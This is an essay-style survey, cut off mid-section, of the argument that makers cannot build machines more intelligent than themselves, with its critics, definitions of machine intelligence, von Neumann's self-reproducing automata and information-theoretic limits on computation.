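# Can humans build machines smarter than themselves? The argument from the limits of human design and its critics

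## The claim that makers cannot build something smarter than themselves

According to the design-limit argument, makers cannot build a machine more intelligent than themselves. The argument comes up in philosophy, computer science and everyday talk about artificial intelligence (AI), often as the question of where a machine would get intelligence that its makers lack. Its critics point to programs that beat their own programmers at chess and many other tasks. A "maker" can be one person, a team or a whole civilisation, and the difference matters because a thousand engineers can build things that no single engineer could. Unless otherwise stated, "maker" here means the team.

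Most people meet the argument in a form like this:

1. To build a machine more intelligent than themselves, makers would have to give it more intelligence than they have.
2. Nobody can give what they do not have.
3. Therefore makers cannot build a machine more intelligent than themselves.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Premise 2 is plainly true of money, but much less obviously true of parents, who give a child a brain without knowing how to make one. Whether it holds for machines depends on what "give" means, and defenders of the argument have at least four different views of that.

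### Why the puzzle seems compelling

In *The Paradox of Up-Creation*, an undated essay on his blog The Technium, the American technology writer Kevin Kelly examines "up-creation," his word for making something that exceeds its maker. He begins with ordinary experience: puppets do not breathe and statues do not reproduce. Our copies of ourselves nearly always turn out worse than the originals, so we come to expect that something is lost in the making.

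Kelly then points out that the expectation often fails and nobody minds. Children outdo their parents, and schoolchildren carry calculators thousands of times better at arithmetic than they will ever be. In his largest example, an unbroken line of descent runs from the first cell, some four billion years ago, to every animal now alive, and natural selection, which he calls a very dumb process, produced minds along the way.

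Kelly sees two ways to account for this and likes neither. One is that the extra ability is new, in which case biologists can describe how it arose (mutation, selection, inheritance) but not, he thinks, why. In a companion essay, The Technium's *Upcreation*, he complains that science has no general theory of how complex things come out of simpler ones, only a couple of dozen partial theories from separate fields. The other is that the ability was always there, in God or in some intelligence built into the universe, and cells and brains merely pass it on. Kelly remarks that this second view doesn't help programmers. It doesn't help the design-limit argument either, because if a greater intelligence can reach the world through something as simple as a cell, it could presumably reach a machine through an engineer.

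Kelly still does not conclude that people can build minds greater than their own. He suspects that a mind must reach a certain level before it can create a greater one. A frog falls short of that level, and a chimpanzee probably does too. We assume that humans collectively reach it, partly, he thinks, because we confuse being able to imagine a greater mind with being able to build one. He calls the evidence to date "negative and bleak", with one glimmer of hope, the 1997 victory of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue over the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He discounts even that victory, arguing that Kasparov lost the second game because a brilliant move convinced him that a human was hiding behind the machine.

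The discount does not work, because a machine that beats the champion also outplays its programmers, whatever the champion believes about where the machine's moves come from. Kelly's evidence also stops at 1997, and the record has grown a great deal since. His point about the threshold is harder to answer. Evolution shows that the lesser can produce the greater given four billion years, but not that people can do the same on purpose.

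### Four versions of the argument

The oldest version treats premise 2 as a law that an effect cannot exceed its cause. René Descartes gave it a classic form in 1641, when he wrote that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect. Such a law allows no exceptions, so any machine that outdoes its makers in one ability refutes it, as a pocket calculator does in arithmetic. A defender can reply that the law covers only intelligence as a whole. But then it is no longer a law about causes and effects in general, and the defender needs a separate reason why intelligence should behave differently from arithmetic.

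The second version concerns programs in particular: a program holds only what its programmers put into it. Ada Lovelace made the point in 1843, when she denied that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine could originate anything. Eric Holloway, an electrical engineer, gave it a mathematical turn in January 2019, in Mind Matters' *Will artificial intelligence design artificial super-intelligence?* He relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be some fact about the world, X a set of data that bears on it, and Z whatever a computer produces by processing X alone. Then

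I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X),

where I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y. If a photograph of a number plate is so blurred that the digits have gone, no software can bring them back from the photograph. Since AI is a form of processing, Holloway reasons, it can never add information to its data.

The theorem is true, but it does not establish the design limit. It limits the information in a program's output to what is in its data, but a program that measures the world can take in facts that no programmer knew. Holloway himself concedes that more data means more information. The theorem also does not account for the work of extracting what the data contain. The number 8,051 determines its prime factors, 83 and 97, so a program that finds them adds no information in the theorem's sense, yet most people who read the answer learn something.

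Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, made the same point less formally in *AI Just Needs a Bigger Truck!* (December 2018). He wrote that all a truck can do is haul and all a computer can do is calculate, so faster computers "are not going to start creating new ideas". He is right that, in principle, the simple machine Alan Turing described in the 1930s could carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. In practice, a fast computer can finish calculations that its programmer could not complete in a lifetime. A single program would refute this version of the claim if it reliably did something its makers had not written into it and could not do themselves.

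A third group of defenders says that designers must understand what they design, and that nobody can understand a mind greater than their own. The popular form of this argument is the adage that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, reported that the earliest printing he could find was in a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited the adage to his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated it to about 1938. By the adage's logic, having a better brain would not help, since that brain would also be harder to understand. But the adage is about one person understanding a whole brain. A team can divide that task among its members, just as engineers can build an airliner although none of them understands every part of it.

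The most developed argument in this family comes from Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and Barry Smith, a philosopher. Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, argued that an AI equal to or beyond human intelligence is impossible for mathematical reasons, and the second edition, Landgrebe and Smith (2025), keeps that core argument. In outline:

1. The human brain is a complex system.
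2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software.
3. Emulating a system requires a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. No such model of a complex system is possible.
5. Therefore nobody can engineer intelligence equal to or greater than ours.

In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport criticizes the argument premise by premise, focusing on the second. He distinguishes emulation, which means doing a thing the way the brain does it, from simulation, which means only getting the same results. Most AI researchers want the results. He also notes that Landgrebe and Smith's defense of the fourth premise covers only "known" types of mathematical model, which leaves room for types that nobody has invented yet. And he asks why the model has to be so exact. A self-driving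 car would be good enough if it had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, even without a proof that it was perfectly safe.

Rapaport's objection to the second premise seems decisive, at least against a claim of impossibility. It is also somewhat odd to count Landgrebe and Smith as defenders of the design limit. Their barrier is the mathematics of complex systems, which would stop a maker of any intelligence, whereas Pugh's barrier rises with the maker's intelligence. Both arguments depend on the assumption that building something requires understanding it, and one machine that performs well by methods its builders cannot explain would refute that assumption.

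Finally, some people claim no law and argue only that nobody has ever done it. François Chollet, the software engineer whom Marks quotes, said there was overwhelming evidence that a single human brain cannot design a greater intelligence. In *Self-improving AI*, the computer scientist John Storrs Hall (2007) carefully set out two arguments from the evidence, though he did not accept the conclusion himself. The first is that many animal species learn, some of them impressively, but every one reaches a limit, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimp-level AI. The second is that AI researchers had been trying to write programs that improve themselves since the 1950s, and every attempt had stalled. Programs that learned from experience could not learn outside a fixed area, while the general ones "learned" only when somebody reprogrammed them. Even Douglas Lenat's AM and Eurisko, which Hall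 thought came closest, worked well for a while and then stopped making progress.

This claim is a generalisation from experience. It can be reasonable for decades and still be refuted by a single success, because past failures don't prove that success is impossible. Until then, its strength depends on why the attempts failed. Holloway, in Mind Matters, attributes recent progress in AI mostly to faster processors and more data, applied to techniques that had hardly changed since the 1970s. If he is right, the earlier failures may have been due more to the computers of the time than to any limit on human designers. Hall adds a reason to doubt the comparison with animals: humans and chimpanzees share nearly all their genes, but only humans live by inventing things, so a limit on chimpanzees is weak evidence of a limit on humans.

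### Two claims that people confuse with it

The claim that makers cannot build something smarter than themselves is different from the claim that machines cannot think at all. Robert Hanna, a philosopher whose praise appears on the publisher's page for Landgrebe and Smith's second edition, writes that AI "cannot, even in principle, be intelligent" in the sense in which people are. Someone who believes that can still accept that an unthinking machine will beat its makers at every test they set. A defender of the design limit can grant that machines think, provided they never think better than we do. Evidence about performance bears directly on the design limit but may not change Hanna's view at all.

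The other extreme is the claim that machines will soon improve themselves without limit. Riley Harris, in *Summary: Against the singularity hypothesis*, describes the supposed process. People build an AI that can improve itself, the improved system is better at making improvements, and the cycle repeats, perhaps very fast, until the machine is far more intelligent than the average human. This process cannot start if the design-limit argument is sound, but even if the argument fails, runaway improvement might never happen. Hall points out that if a human builds a machine of equal intelligence, and that machine builds another equal, intelligence has not grown. Even a machine somewhat better than its makers might find the next step too hard. Holloway compares this to driving from Maryland towards the United Kingdom, which goes well until the Atlantic coast.

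An argument against runaway improvement, such as Holloway's, does not prove that machines can never surpass their makers, and a program that surpasses its makers is not proof that runaway improvement is coming.

### Programs, training and ratings

A program is a list of instructions that a computer carries out exactly. In the simplest case, a programmer writes every rule the program follows, such as charging half price if the customer is under twelve.

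A search program needs fewer rules. It generates possible moves or answers, examines their consequences and keeps the best. If every chess position has 30 legal moves, there are 900 positions to examine after one move by each side and 810,000 after two. The programmer supplies the rules of chess and a way to score positions, and the computer examines them.

Training sets a program's behaviour by automatic adjustment instead of hand-written rules. Usually the program is a neural network, which is made of many simple units joined by numerical weights. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. A training procedure compares the output with the right answer, adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. People write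 the procedure and usually choose the examples, but nobody writes the final weights. In self-play, the program plays against copies of itself and the results of the games determine the adjustments, so it can learn without examples from people.

To compare players, human or machine, chess organisations use ratings, numbers for playing strength that they compute from results. In the Elo system, which takes its name from the physicist Arpad Elo, only the difference between two ratings matters. If one player is rated d points above another, that player's expected share of the points is

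1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with a win worth one point and a draw half. A lead of 200 gives about 0.76. Over a hundred games the stronger player should take about 76 points, for instance from 60 wins, 32 draws and 8 losses. A lead of 400 gives about 91%. Glicko-2, a later system, also keeps track of how uncertain each rating is. Ratings from separate pools of players are not directly comparable, so a program that has only ever played other programs has a number that says little about how it would fare against people.

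Outside games, researchers mostly use benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers, which both people and machines can attempt. Once the best systems all score near the maximum, the benchmark is saturated, and researchers can no longer use it to tell which is better.

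## What it means for a machine to be smarter than its makers

A rating or benchmark score can show who does better at a task, but not whether doing better at it makes the winner smarter. Hardly anybody thinks a pocket calculator is smarter than its designers, so a defender of the design-limit argument can concede that it is better at arithmetic, but then has to explain what a machine would need to do to be smarter than its makers. The answer depends on which tasks matter, who the machine is compared with, and how much time and computing power each side may use.

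### Tasks, opponents and resources

A machine has narrow superiority if it does better than the best humans at one task or a small family of tasks, and general superiority if it does so at nearly all intellectual tasks. The gap between the two is wide, since a machine could outdo people at half of everything they do without reaching general superiority.

Comparing a machine with more people does not always set a higher standard. Garry Kasparov once won a chess game against thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum and were led by four chess masters. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, cites this game in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). MIRI concludes that human brains often combine inefficiently, presumably because speech is such a slow way to share thoughts.

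Engineers can achieve more together than any of them could alone. In an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later answered, François Chollet wrote that civilisation as a whole would create superhuman AI. If he is right, a machine that outperforms every individual engineer may still not outperform its maker, civilisation. Machines have already done so at some individual tasks. AlphaGo Zero, for example, taught itself the board game Go in three days and surpassed everything that human players had learned about it.

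A machine may also beat its makers because it has more computing resources. A chess engine may examine millions of positions while its opponent examines a few dozen, and W. Ross Ashby's distinction between beating a designer and outplaying him matters most in such cases. Legg and Hutter (2007) argued in *Universal Intelligence* that limits on computing resources do not belong in a definition of intelligence. They pointed out that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would rank it above humans because its brain was smaller. They are right about the rat, but nobody doubts that makers can give a machine speed, so a defender of the design limit may reasonably ask what advantage the machine would have without it.

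### Success in every possible environment

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and condensed them into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent is anything that acts, and an environment is anything that responds, such as a game or a maze. After each action, the environment gives the agent an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, an intelligent agent notices and changes its guess.

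Their measure adds up an agent's success over all environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every μ in E.

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ, so each extra bit halves an environment's weight. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

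The weights favour simple environments because Legg and Hutter wanted to reward the use of Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits. Nearly everyone expects 10 to follow 2, 4, 6, 8, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

Suppose only three environments exist: a coin game with a 3-bit description, a maze with 5 bits and chess with 10. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1,024. A perfect chess player that earns nothing elsewhere scores about 0.001. An agent that earns half the possible reward in the coin game and the maze, and nothing at chess, scores about 0.078, or 80 times as much. Legg and Hutter likewise ranked the real Deep Blue below a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward.

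The formula does not limit scores to the human level. The highest score goes to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter defined mathematically and that no computer can run. Legg and Hutter were not sure that people would score well, since much of the human brain specialises in handling signals from human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might compare favourably. By this measure, people may already have built something more intelligent than themselves, but nobody can check because no program can compute K for every environment.

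The weights have also attracted criticism. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100 bits. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the weights.

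Leike and Hutter (2015) reported a more damaging result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. The length of the shortest program depends on the programming language, or more exactly on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Hutter had expected this choice to make little difference for highly intelligent machines, but Leike and Hutter proved that it can determine almost the whole score. For example, a reference machine can give nearly all the weight to an environment in which one particular first action brings full reward forever and any other brings none. The agent's score then depends almost entirely on its first action. With choices of this kind, AIXI can score near the bottom of the scale, and an agent that does nothing can score near the top. Such reference machines are contrived, but nobody has found a principled way to pick a natural one. I would not trust the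 measure to settle a close comparison between a machine and its makers.

### Learning from little practice

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. If two systems have the same built-in knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither could know in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The definition also accounts for how much the new situations differ from the old ones.

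On this view, a machine's skill alone is little proof of intelligence, because its makers can produce that skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying practically unlimited training. Chollet argues that if an engineer solves a type of IQ puzzle and turns the solution into code, the code is no more intelligent than the ink and paper of a written proof. OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, beat top players after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play, but within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found reliable ways to beat it. A person who plays chess well, by contrast, must have used a general ability to learn it, since nobody is born knowing the game.

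A defender of the design limit could use this definition to discount many of the machines' victories. But Chollet himself sees no reason to think that human efficiency is an upper bound, and he allows that people may build systems more intelligent than themselves. His definition also seems incomplete. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) calls efficient learning a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the intuitive notion of intelligence reduces entirely to it. A machine might need a thousand times as much practice as a person and then prove theorems that no person could prove. By Chollet's definition it might still be less intelligent than its makers, which seems odd.

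### A measure that favours the maker

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (Alexander, 2019) defines intelligence in a way that makes something close to the design limit a theorem. Alexander's agents do nothing but derive truths forever, and he ranks them by the ordinals they can name. Ordinals continue counting past infinity. After 0, 1, 2 and all the other whole numbers comes ω, then ω + 1, and so on. A program names an ordinal by printing programs that name smaller ones, and the ordinal it names is the smallest one above all of those.

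Now suppose that agent A knows the code of agent B, and also knows that everything B believes is true.

1. A can write a program that prints every ordinal name that B will ever recognise as genuine.
2. A knows that all those names are genuine, so A knows that the new program is a genuine name too.
3. The new program names an ordinal above all of B's.
4. Therefore A ranks above B.

One theorem implies that a maker who knew a machine's code, and knew that all its beliefs were true, would have to be more intelligent than the machine. The theorem covers only ideal reasoners with unlimited time, so it does not settle the question for real machines. It also does not rule out engineers building a machine smarter than themselves if they know every line of its program but not whether its conclusions are true.

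### Grades of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom set a higher standard than general superiority. He defined a superintelligence as one that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and he described three forms. Speed superintelligence does everything a human mind can do, but much faster. Collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform anything that exists now. Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as humans are smarter than other animals.

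The design limit is a much weaker obstacle to speed and collective superintelligence than to quality superintelligence. If people built a machine only as intelligent as themselves, they could get more ideas per hour, though not better ones than their own, by running it on faster hardware or running a million copies.

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a grid to grade AI systems by how close they come to artificial general intelligence (AGI). One axis separates narrow systems from general ones. The other rates performance as Emerging (about the level of an unskilled person), Competent, Expert or Virtuoso (the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults), or Superhuman (better than everyone). They graded the chess engine Stockfish as Superhuman but narrow, and the chatbots of 2023 as general but only Emerging. They graded no general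 system as Superhuman. The grid compares machines with skilled adults rather than with their makers, but a Superhuman general system would also outperform each of its makers individually.

### Does "smarter" have a single meaning?

Kevin Kelly, who doubted that people could create minds greater than their own, makes a more radical objection in *The AI Cargo Cult* (2017), arguing that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel remembers the locations of several thousand acorns for years, which no human can do, but is dim in other ways. He thinks machines will also exceed us in some dimensions and not in others. He compares them to the machines of the industrial revolution, which as a class beat every human physical feat, although no single machine beats an average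 person at everything.

Kelly is right that there is often no answer to which of two minds is smarter, but sometimes there is. Suppose A and B take tests of a hundred abilities, and A does at least as well on every test and better on some. Then A has the higher average however we weight the tests, as long as each counts for something. Kelly predicts that no machine will ever outdo us in this way, because engineers always face trade-offs and a mind that does everything will do nothing best. That prediction makes sense only if beating us at everything would mean something. The design-limit argument also requires "smarter" to mean something, because otherwise the claim that makers cannot build anything smarter than themselves would be meaningless.

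The trade-off may also be smaller than Kelly thinks. MIRI compares several ways of predicting a coin. One rule always gives heads a 73% chance. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50% and adjusts its estimate after each toss. If the true chance is 73%, it gets close within a couple of hundred tosses, and it would approach 7% just as well if that were the true chance. A person does better still, because they can notice a repeating pattern of heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule would only estimate that heads comes up a third of the time. Each more general predictor is only slightly less accurate than the narrower one on the coins that suit the narrower one.

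However, Leike and Hutter proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some, because for any agent one can construct an environment that rewards its choice and punishes its rival's. The reply to Kelly therefore has to be limited to the dimensions that matter, and someone has to choose them. Chollet chooses the tasks that matter to humans, which seems right here because the question is whether a machine can outdo humans.

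### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch accepts that people could build a machine as intelligent as themselves, but denies that anything could surpass them in kind. His argument, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), runs roughly as follows:

1. People can create explanations of how the world works.
2. This ability is universal: given enough time and memory, people could understand anything that anyone could understand.
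3. Nothing can understand more than everything that is understandable.
4. Therefore a machine could be another universal explainer, but not a higher kind of mind.

If the machine is faster or remembers more, Deutsch adds, people can make up the difference by using computers themselves.

The second premise is a bold conjecture, and even if it is true, it depends heavily on the condition "given enough time and memory". As with Marks's truck, something possible in principle can be hopeless in practice. A patient person could carry out a chess engine's calculations with pencil and paper, but if the engine examines ten million positions a second and the person manages one a minute, one second of the engine's calculation would take the person 19 years. The person could use a computer instead, as Deutsch suggests, but then the computer would be doing the work that was supposed to show that the person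 is the machine's equal.

Deutsch's argument, if sound, rules out a mind whose thoughts people could never follow, but it still allows for a machine that understands in an afternoon what would take its makers a thousand years. I think most people would call that machine smarter than its makers.

### The verdicts on three machines

The calculator and the chess engine are easy to judge, because each is better than its makers at a narrow task and can do almost nothing else. A present-day language model is much harder to judge. It is a program that learns from an enormous body of text and can then answer questions, write prose and write code. It handles more subjects and languages than any of its makers, but people still do better at some tasks.

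Chollet's definition is especially hard to apply. A model trains on text that would take a person many lifetimes to read, which makes it look like a very inefficient learner, but once trained it can often pick up a new task from a few examples. The training could count as experience, like a person's schooling, or as built-in knowledge, like what evolution gave people. Either way, Chollet would want to adjust for it before comparing the model with a human, and nobody agrees on how large the adjustment should be.

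The table applies each standard to all three machines.

| Standard for "smarter" | Pocket calculator | Chess engine | Present-day language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than its designers at one task | Yes, at arithmetic | Yes, at chess | Yes, at many tasks |
| Better than the best human at one task | Yes | Yes | Yes, at some tasks |
| Better at one task with equal steps or look-ahead | No, apart from making fewer slips | Disputed | Unclear |
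| Better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks | No | No | Not established |
| Universal intelligence (weighted reward) | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Unknown, since nobody can compute the score |
| Efficiency in acquiring skills | No, it learns nothing | No, it has one skill | Disputed |
| Bostrom's superintelligence, in any form | No | No | Not established |
| *Levels of AGI* | Not AI at all | Superhuman, but narrow | General; the chatbots of 2023 were Emerging |
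| Many separate dimensions | Ahead on one | Ahead on one | Ahead on some, behind on others |
| Universal explainers | No | No | No; at best an equal in kind |

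## Can more come out of a machine than its makers put in?

If a chess engine plays better than its designers, the extra ability has to come from somewhere. Premise 2 of the design-limit argument, that nobody can give what they do not have, implies that it cannot have come from the designers. Philosophers once defended this premise as a law about causes, and more recent writers defend it as a law about information.

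### Descartes on causes and effects

Descartes needed his principle for a proof that God exists. In the Third Meditation he finds in himself the idea of an infinite and perfect being. He holds that an idea must have a cause with at least as much reality as the idea represents, and he concludes that only an infinite being could have caused this one. He also applies the principle to physical things. A stone can come only from something that contains everything in the stone "either formally or eminently", meaning that the cause has the same properties or has them in some higher form. Likewise, only something at least as perfect as heat can warm a cold object.

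Descartes uses "reality" here to mean a thing's rank, not its ability. He recognizes three grades, from lowest to highest: properties such as shape, finite things that exist on their own, and God. He puts himself and a stone in the same grade. A chess computer and its programmer would also share that grade, however well the computer plays, so the principle does not limit the computer's intelligence.

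A defender could reply that Descartes also calls whatever has more reality "more perfect", and that intelligence is a perfection. But in the same Meditation Descartes remarks that his own knowledge is gradually increasing and that he sees nothing to stop it from increasing forever, denying only that it could become infinite. His principle also concerns the "total cause" of a thing. A machine's total cause includes its hardware, data and opponents as well as its makers, so the machine could exceed its makers without exceeding its total cause.

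The word "eminently" creates another difficulty. Two cold sticks become hot if someone rubs them together. Descartes could answer that the motion contains the heat eminently, but if this means only that motion can produce heat, the principle is empty, because it amounts to the claim that causes can produce whatever they can produce. A defender who wants to derive a limit on machines from the principle would need a way to tell, before anyone builds the machine, whether its makers contain its intelligence eminently, and Descartes does not provide one.

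### Evolution

In 1868 R. B. MacKenzie, a critic of Darwin, complained that the theory of evolution put "Absolute Ignorance" in the place of a wise creator. He summed up the theory as claiming that even the finest machine can come about without anyone knowing how to build it, which he thought was absurd. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Darwin's "strange inversion of reasoning"* (2009), accepted the description and argued that Darwin was right. He credited Alan Turing with a similar inversion, that a perfect computing machine does not need to know what arithmetic is. Dennett recalled in a talk for Big Think that when Turing began his work, "computer" was a job title, and employers typically hired people with mathematics degrees.

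Natural selection needs only copying, occasional copying errors, and an environment in which some copies leave more descendants than others. It can achieve so much because it keeps partial successes. Suppose a thief knows none of the digits that open a lock with 20 ten-digit dials. If he must get every digit right at once, he faces 10^20 combinations. If each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, he needs at most 200 tries. Evolution resembles the clicking lock wherever small changes to an organism bring small gains. In The Technium, Kelly similarly observes that each generation was only a tiny bit "more" than the one before.

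The maker in this case is a process, not a person or a team. Its success refutes any general law that intelligence can come only from an equal or greater intelligence, unless a greater intelligence was at work behind it. People can also copy the method. W. Ross Ashby, for example, proposed using random variation in a chess machine.

### Von Neumann's threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design some of the first electronic computers, pointed out in a December 1949 lecture that people hold contradictory beliefs about whether things can produce something more complicated than themselves. Anyone who looks at living things can see that they do, since today's organisms descend from vastly simpler ones. But anyone who thinks about machine tools finds the opposite equally obvious, because an automaton that builds another must contain a complete description of it and rules for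 assembling it, which seems to make the builder more complicated. By "complication" von Neumann meant "the potentiality to do things", which is closer to ability than to intricacy.

He had already worked out an answer in a lecture of 1948, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*. He imagined a reservoir with a practically unlimited supply of about a dozen kinds of parts, and an automaton that floats among them and assembles them. In his later versions the parts included girders, artificial muscles, simplified neurons, and devices that weld or cut. The construction goes like this:

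1. Automaton A reads an instruction, which is itself a chain of parts, and builds whatever the instruction describes.
2. Automaton B copies any instruction.
3. Automaton C controls the other two. It has A build the object and B copy the instruction, then inserts the copy into the new object and releases it.
4. Call the three together D. Write an instruction that describes D, and insert it into D. The result is E.
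5. E builds another D and gives it a copy of the instruction, which makes it another E.

The instruction describes only D and does not have to describe itself, so there is no vicious circle. A machine can therefore build something exactly as complicated as itself, and the belief about machine tools is false.

Von Neumann then added that if the instruction describes both D and some other device F, the automaton reproduces and also builds F. An accidental change to the part about F gives offspring that still reproduce but build a different device, much like a harmless mutation. He concluded that automata below a critical size can build only simpler automata, while above that size construction "can become explosive", with each automaton building others more capable than itself. He guessed that the threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate. *Von Neumann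 and Natural Selection*, a set of lecture notes from Indiana University, describes this growth in complexity, more than self-reproduction alone, as his main goal.

His case for growth is weaker than his case for reproduction. He conceded that A can build something larger than itself only if somebody gives it a correspondingly larger instruction, so the added complication comes from the instruction. If nobody writes a better instruction, the added complication has to come from accidental changes that happen to help. He also said that nobody yet knew how to measure complication. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* addresses part of that problem by giving each system a "generation rank". The paper proves that the rank falls from parent to descendant in most cases, but also that a threshold exists.

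Kelly suspects that a mind must reach a certain level before it can create a greater one. This threshold has little to do with von Neumann's, although the two ideas sound alike. Bacteria are presumably above von Neumann's threshold, since they reproduce and can evolve into something more complicated, but no bacterium has ever designed anything.

### Two limits on information

Eric Holloway's argument relied on the data processing inequality, I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X): the output Z that a computer produces from data X alone reveals no more about a fact Y than X does. I is called mutual information, and it measures how much uncertainty about one thing disappears when somebody learns the other. Uncertainty is measured by Claude Shannon's entropy:

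H(Y) = Σ P(y) × log₂(1/P(y)), summed over every possible value y.

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a roll of a fair eight-sided die has 3 bits. If Y is the number rolled and X is a report that the number is odd or even, the report reduces the uncertainty from 3 bits to 2, so the mutual information I(Y; X) is 1 bit. A program that has only the report cannot recover the other 2 bits.

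Entropy depends on probabilities, so it is awkward to apply to a single object such as a finished program. Kolmogorov complexity, the K in Legg and Hutter's formula, does not have this drawback. For a string x, K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low K, because a short loop prints them. A million coin tosses almost certainly have a K close to a million, because hardly any such sequence has a description much shorter than itself. The corresponding limit is

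K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + constant.

Here x is the input, f is a procedure that a computer carries out on it, and f(x) is the output. K(f) is the length of the shortest program for f, and the constant depends on the programming language but not on x or f. The proof joins the shortest program for x to the shortest program for f with a few instructions that pass the result of the first to the second. The combined program prints f(x).

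Let x be the rules and data the makers supply, and f the training procedure they wrote. The output is the finished machine, and its K can hardly exceed the K of what the makers supplied. True randomness during training could add to K, but computers usually generate their "random" numbers by a fixed procedure. Premise 2 therefore seems to be a theorem.

### Conservation of information

William Dembski, a mathematician and advocate of intelligent design, and Robert Marks, who compared computers to trucks, made a related argument about search. If a blind search finds its target with probability p and a better search finds it with probability q, they call log₂(q/p) the "active information" in the better search. For the lock, 200 blind tries succeed with probability 2 × 10^−18 and 200 tries guided by the clicks are certain to succeed, so the clicks provide about 59 bits of active information.

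They then ask where the better search came from. Suppose we pick a search at random from all possible searches, whose average probability of success is p. At most a fraction p/q of them can have a success rate of q or more, since otherwise the average would be above p. The chance of picking a search with success rate q and then finding the target with it is therefore at most (p/q) × q, which is p, so the two steps together are no more likely to succeed than the blind search. Dembski and Marks call this the conservation of information, and Dembski infers that the information must ultimately come from an intelligent source.

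The calculation is correct, but it gives every possible search the same probability. The population geneticist Joe Felsenstein and the computer scientist Tom English objected in 2015 that most of these searches are unlike anything in nature. Real organisms have genes that affect how well they reproduce, and in ordinary physics distant things interact only weakly, so a small change usually has a small effect. Partial improvements can therefore help an organism reproduce without anyone having arranged it.

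The argument gives even less support to the design limit. If every bit of active information must have a source, that source can still be something other than the programmer. An apprentice who has heard about the clicks but knows none of the digits can write a program that opens the lock. The 59 bits come from the lock. Chess programs similarly get information from the rules, which determine who has won, so a program can establish that a move works even if its programmer doesn't know that it does.

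Holloway, who published a paper with Marks on this subject in 2018, told a popular version as a fable in Mind Matters' *Could One Single Machine Invent Everything?* An inventor offers a king a machine that will go on inventing new things forever, and the king's adviser objects:

1. The shortest recipe for the machine is, say, 100 lines long.
2. Every invention is new, so its recipe contains something that cannot be derived from the other recipes.
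3. After 1,000 inventions, the shortest recipe for all of them together must be at least 1,000 lines long.
4. But the machine's 100 lines have produced them all, which is a contradiction.

Holloway concludes that computers "can never originate, they only regurgitate". He is applying the limit on K, and his conclusion depends on what he means by "new". A short program can list, one after another, all the theorems that follow from the axioms of geometry. By his standard, Pythagoras' theorem would not be new to someone who had the axioms, and neither would most of mathematics.

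The fable also treats randomness too briefly. The inventor's machine uses random input, which is not part of the 100 lines, but he concedes that a fixed test for good inventions would let through only a narrow range. A fixed test need not be so restrictive. "Beats the reigning champion at chess" is a very short test, and it could admit chess programs of any length that work in ways nobody has thought of. Finally, the adviser reassures the king that human inventiveness may have no such limit, because people may not be machines, but that claim needs its own argument.

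### What the rules of chess already settle

The rules of chess determine, for every position, whether White wins, Black wins or the game is drawn if both sides play perfectly, and therefore which moves are best. A procedure called minimax can find these moves in principle. It follows every possible continuation to the end of the game, marks each final position as a win, loss or draw, and works backwards on the assumption that each player always chooses the best option. Minimax is a short program, and Finzi, Qiu and colleagues point out in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that the rules take up only a few hundred bytes. A perfect chess player therefore has a very low K. Its moves also have no entropy, since the rules and the position determine which moves are best.

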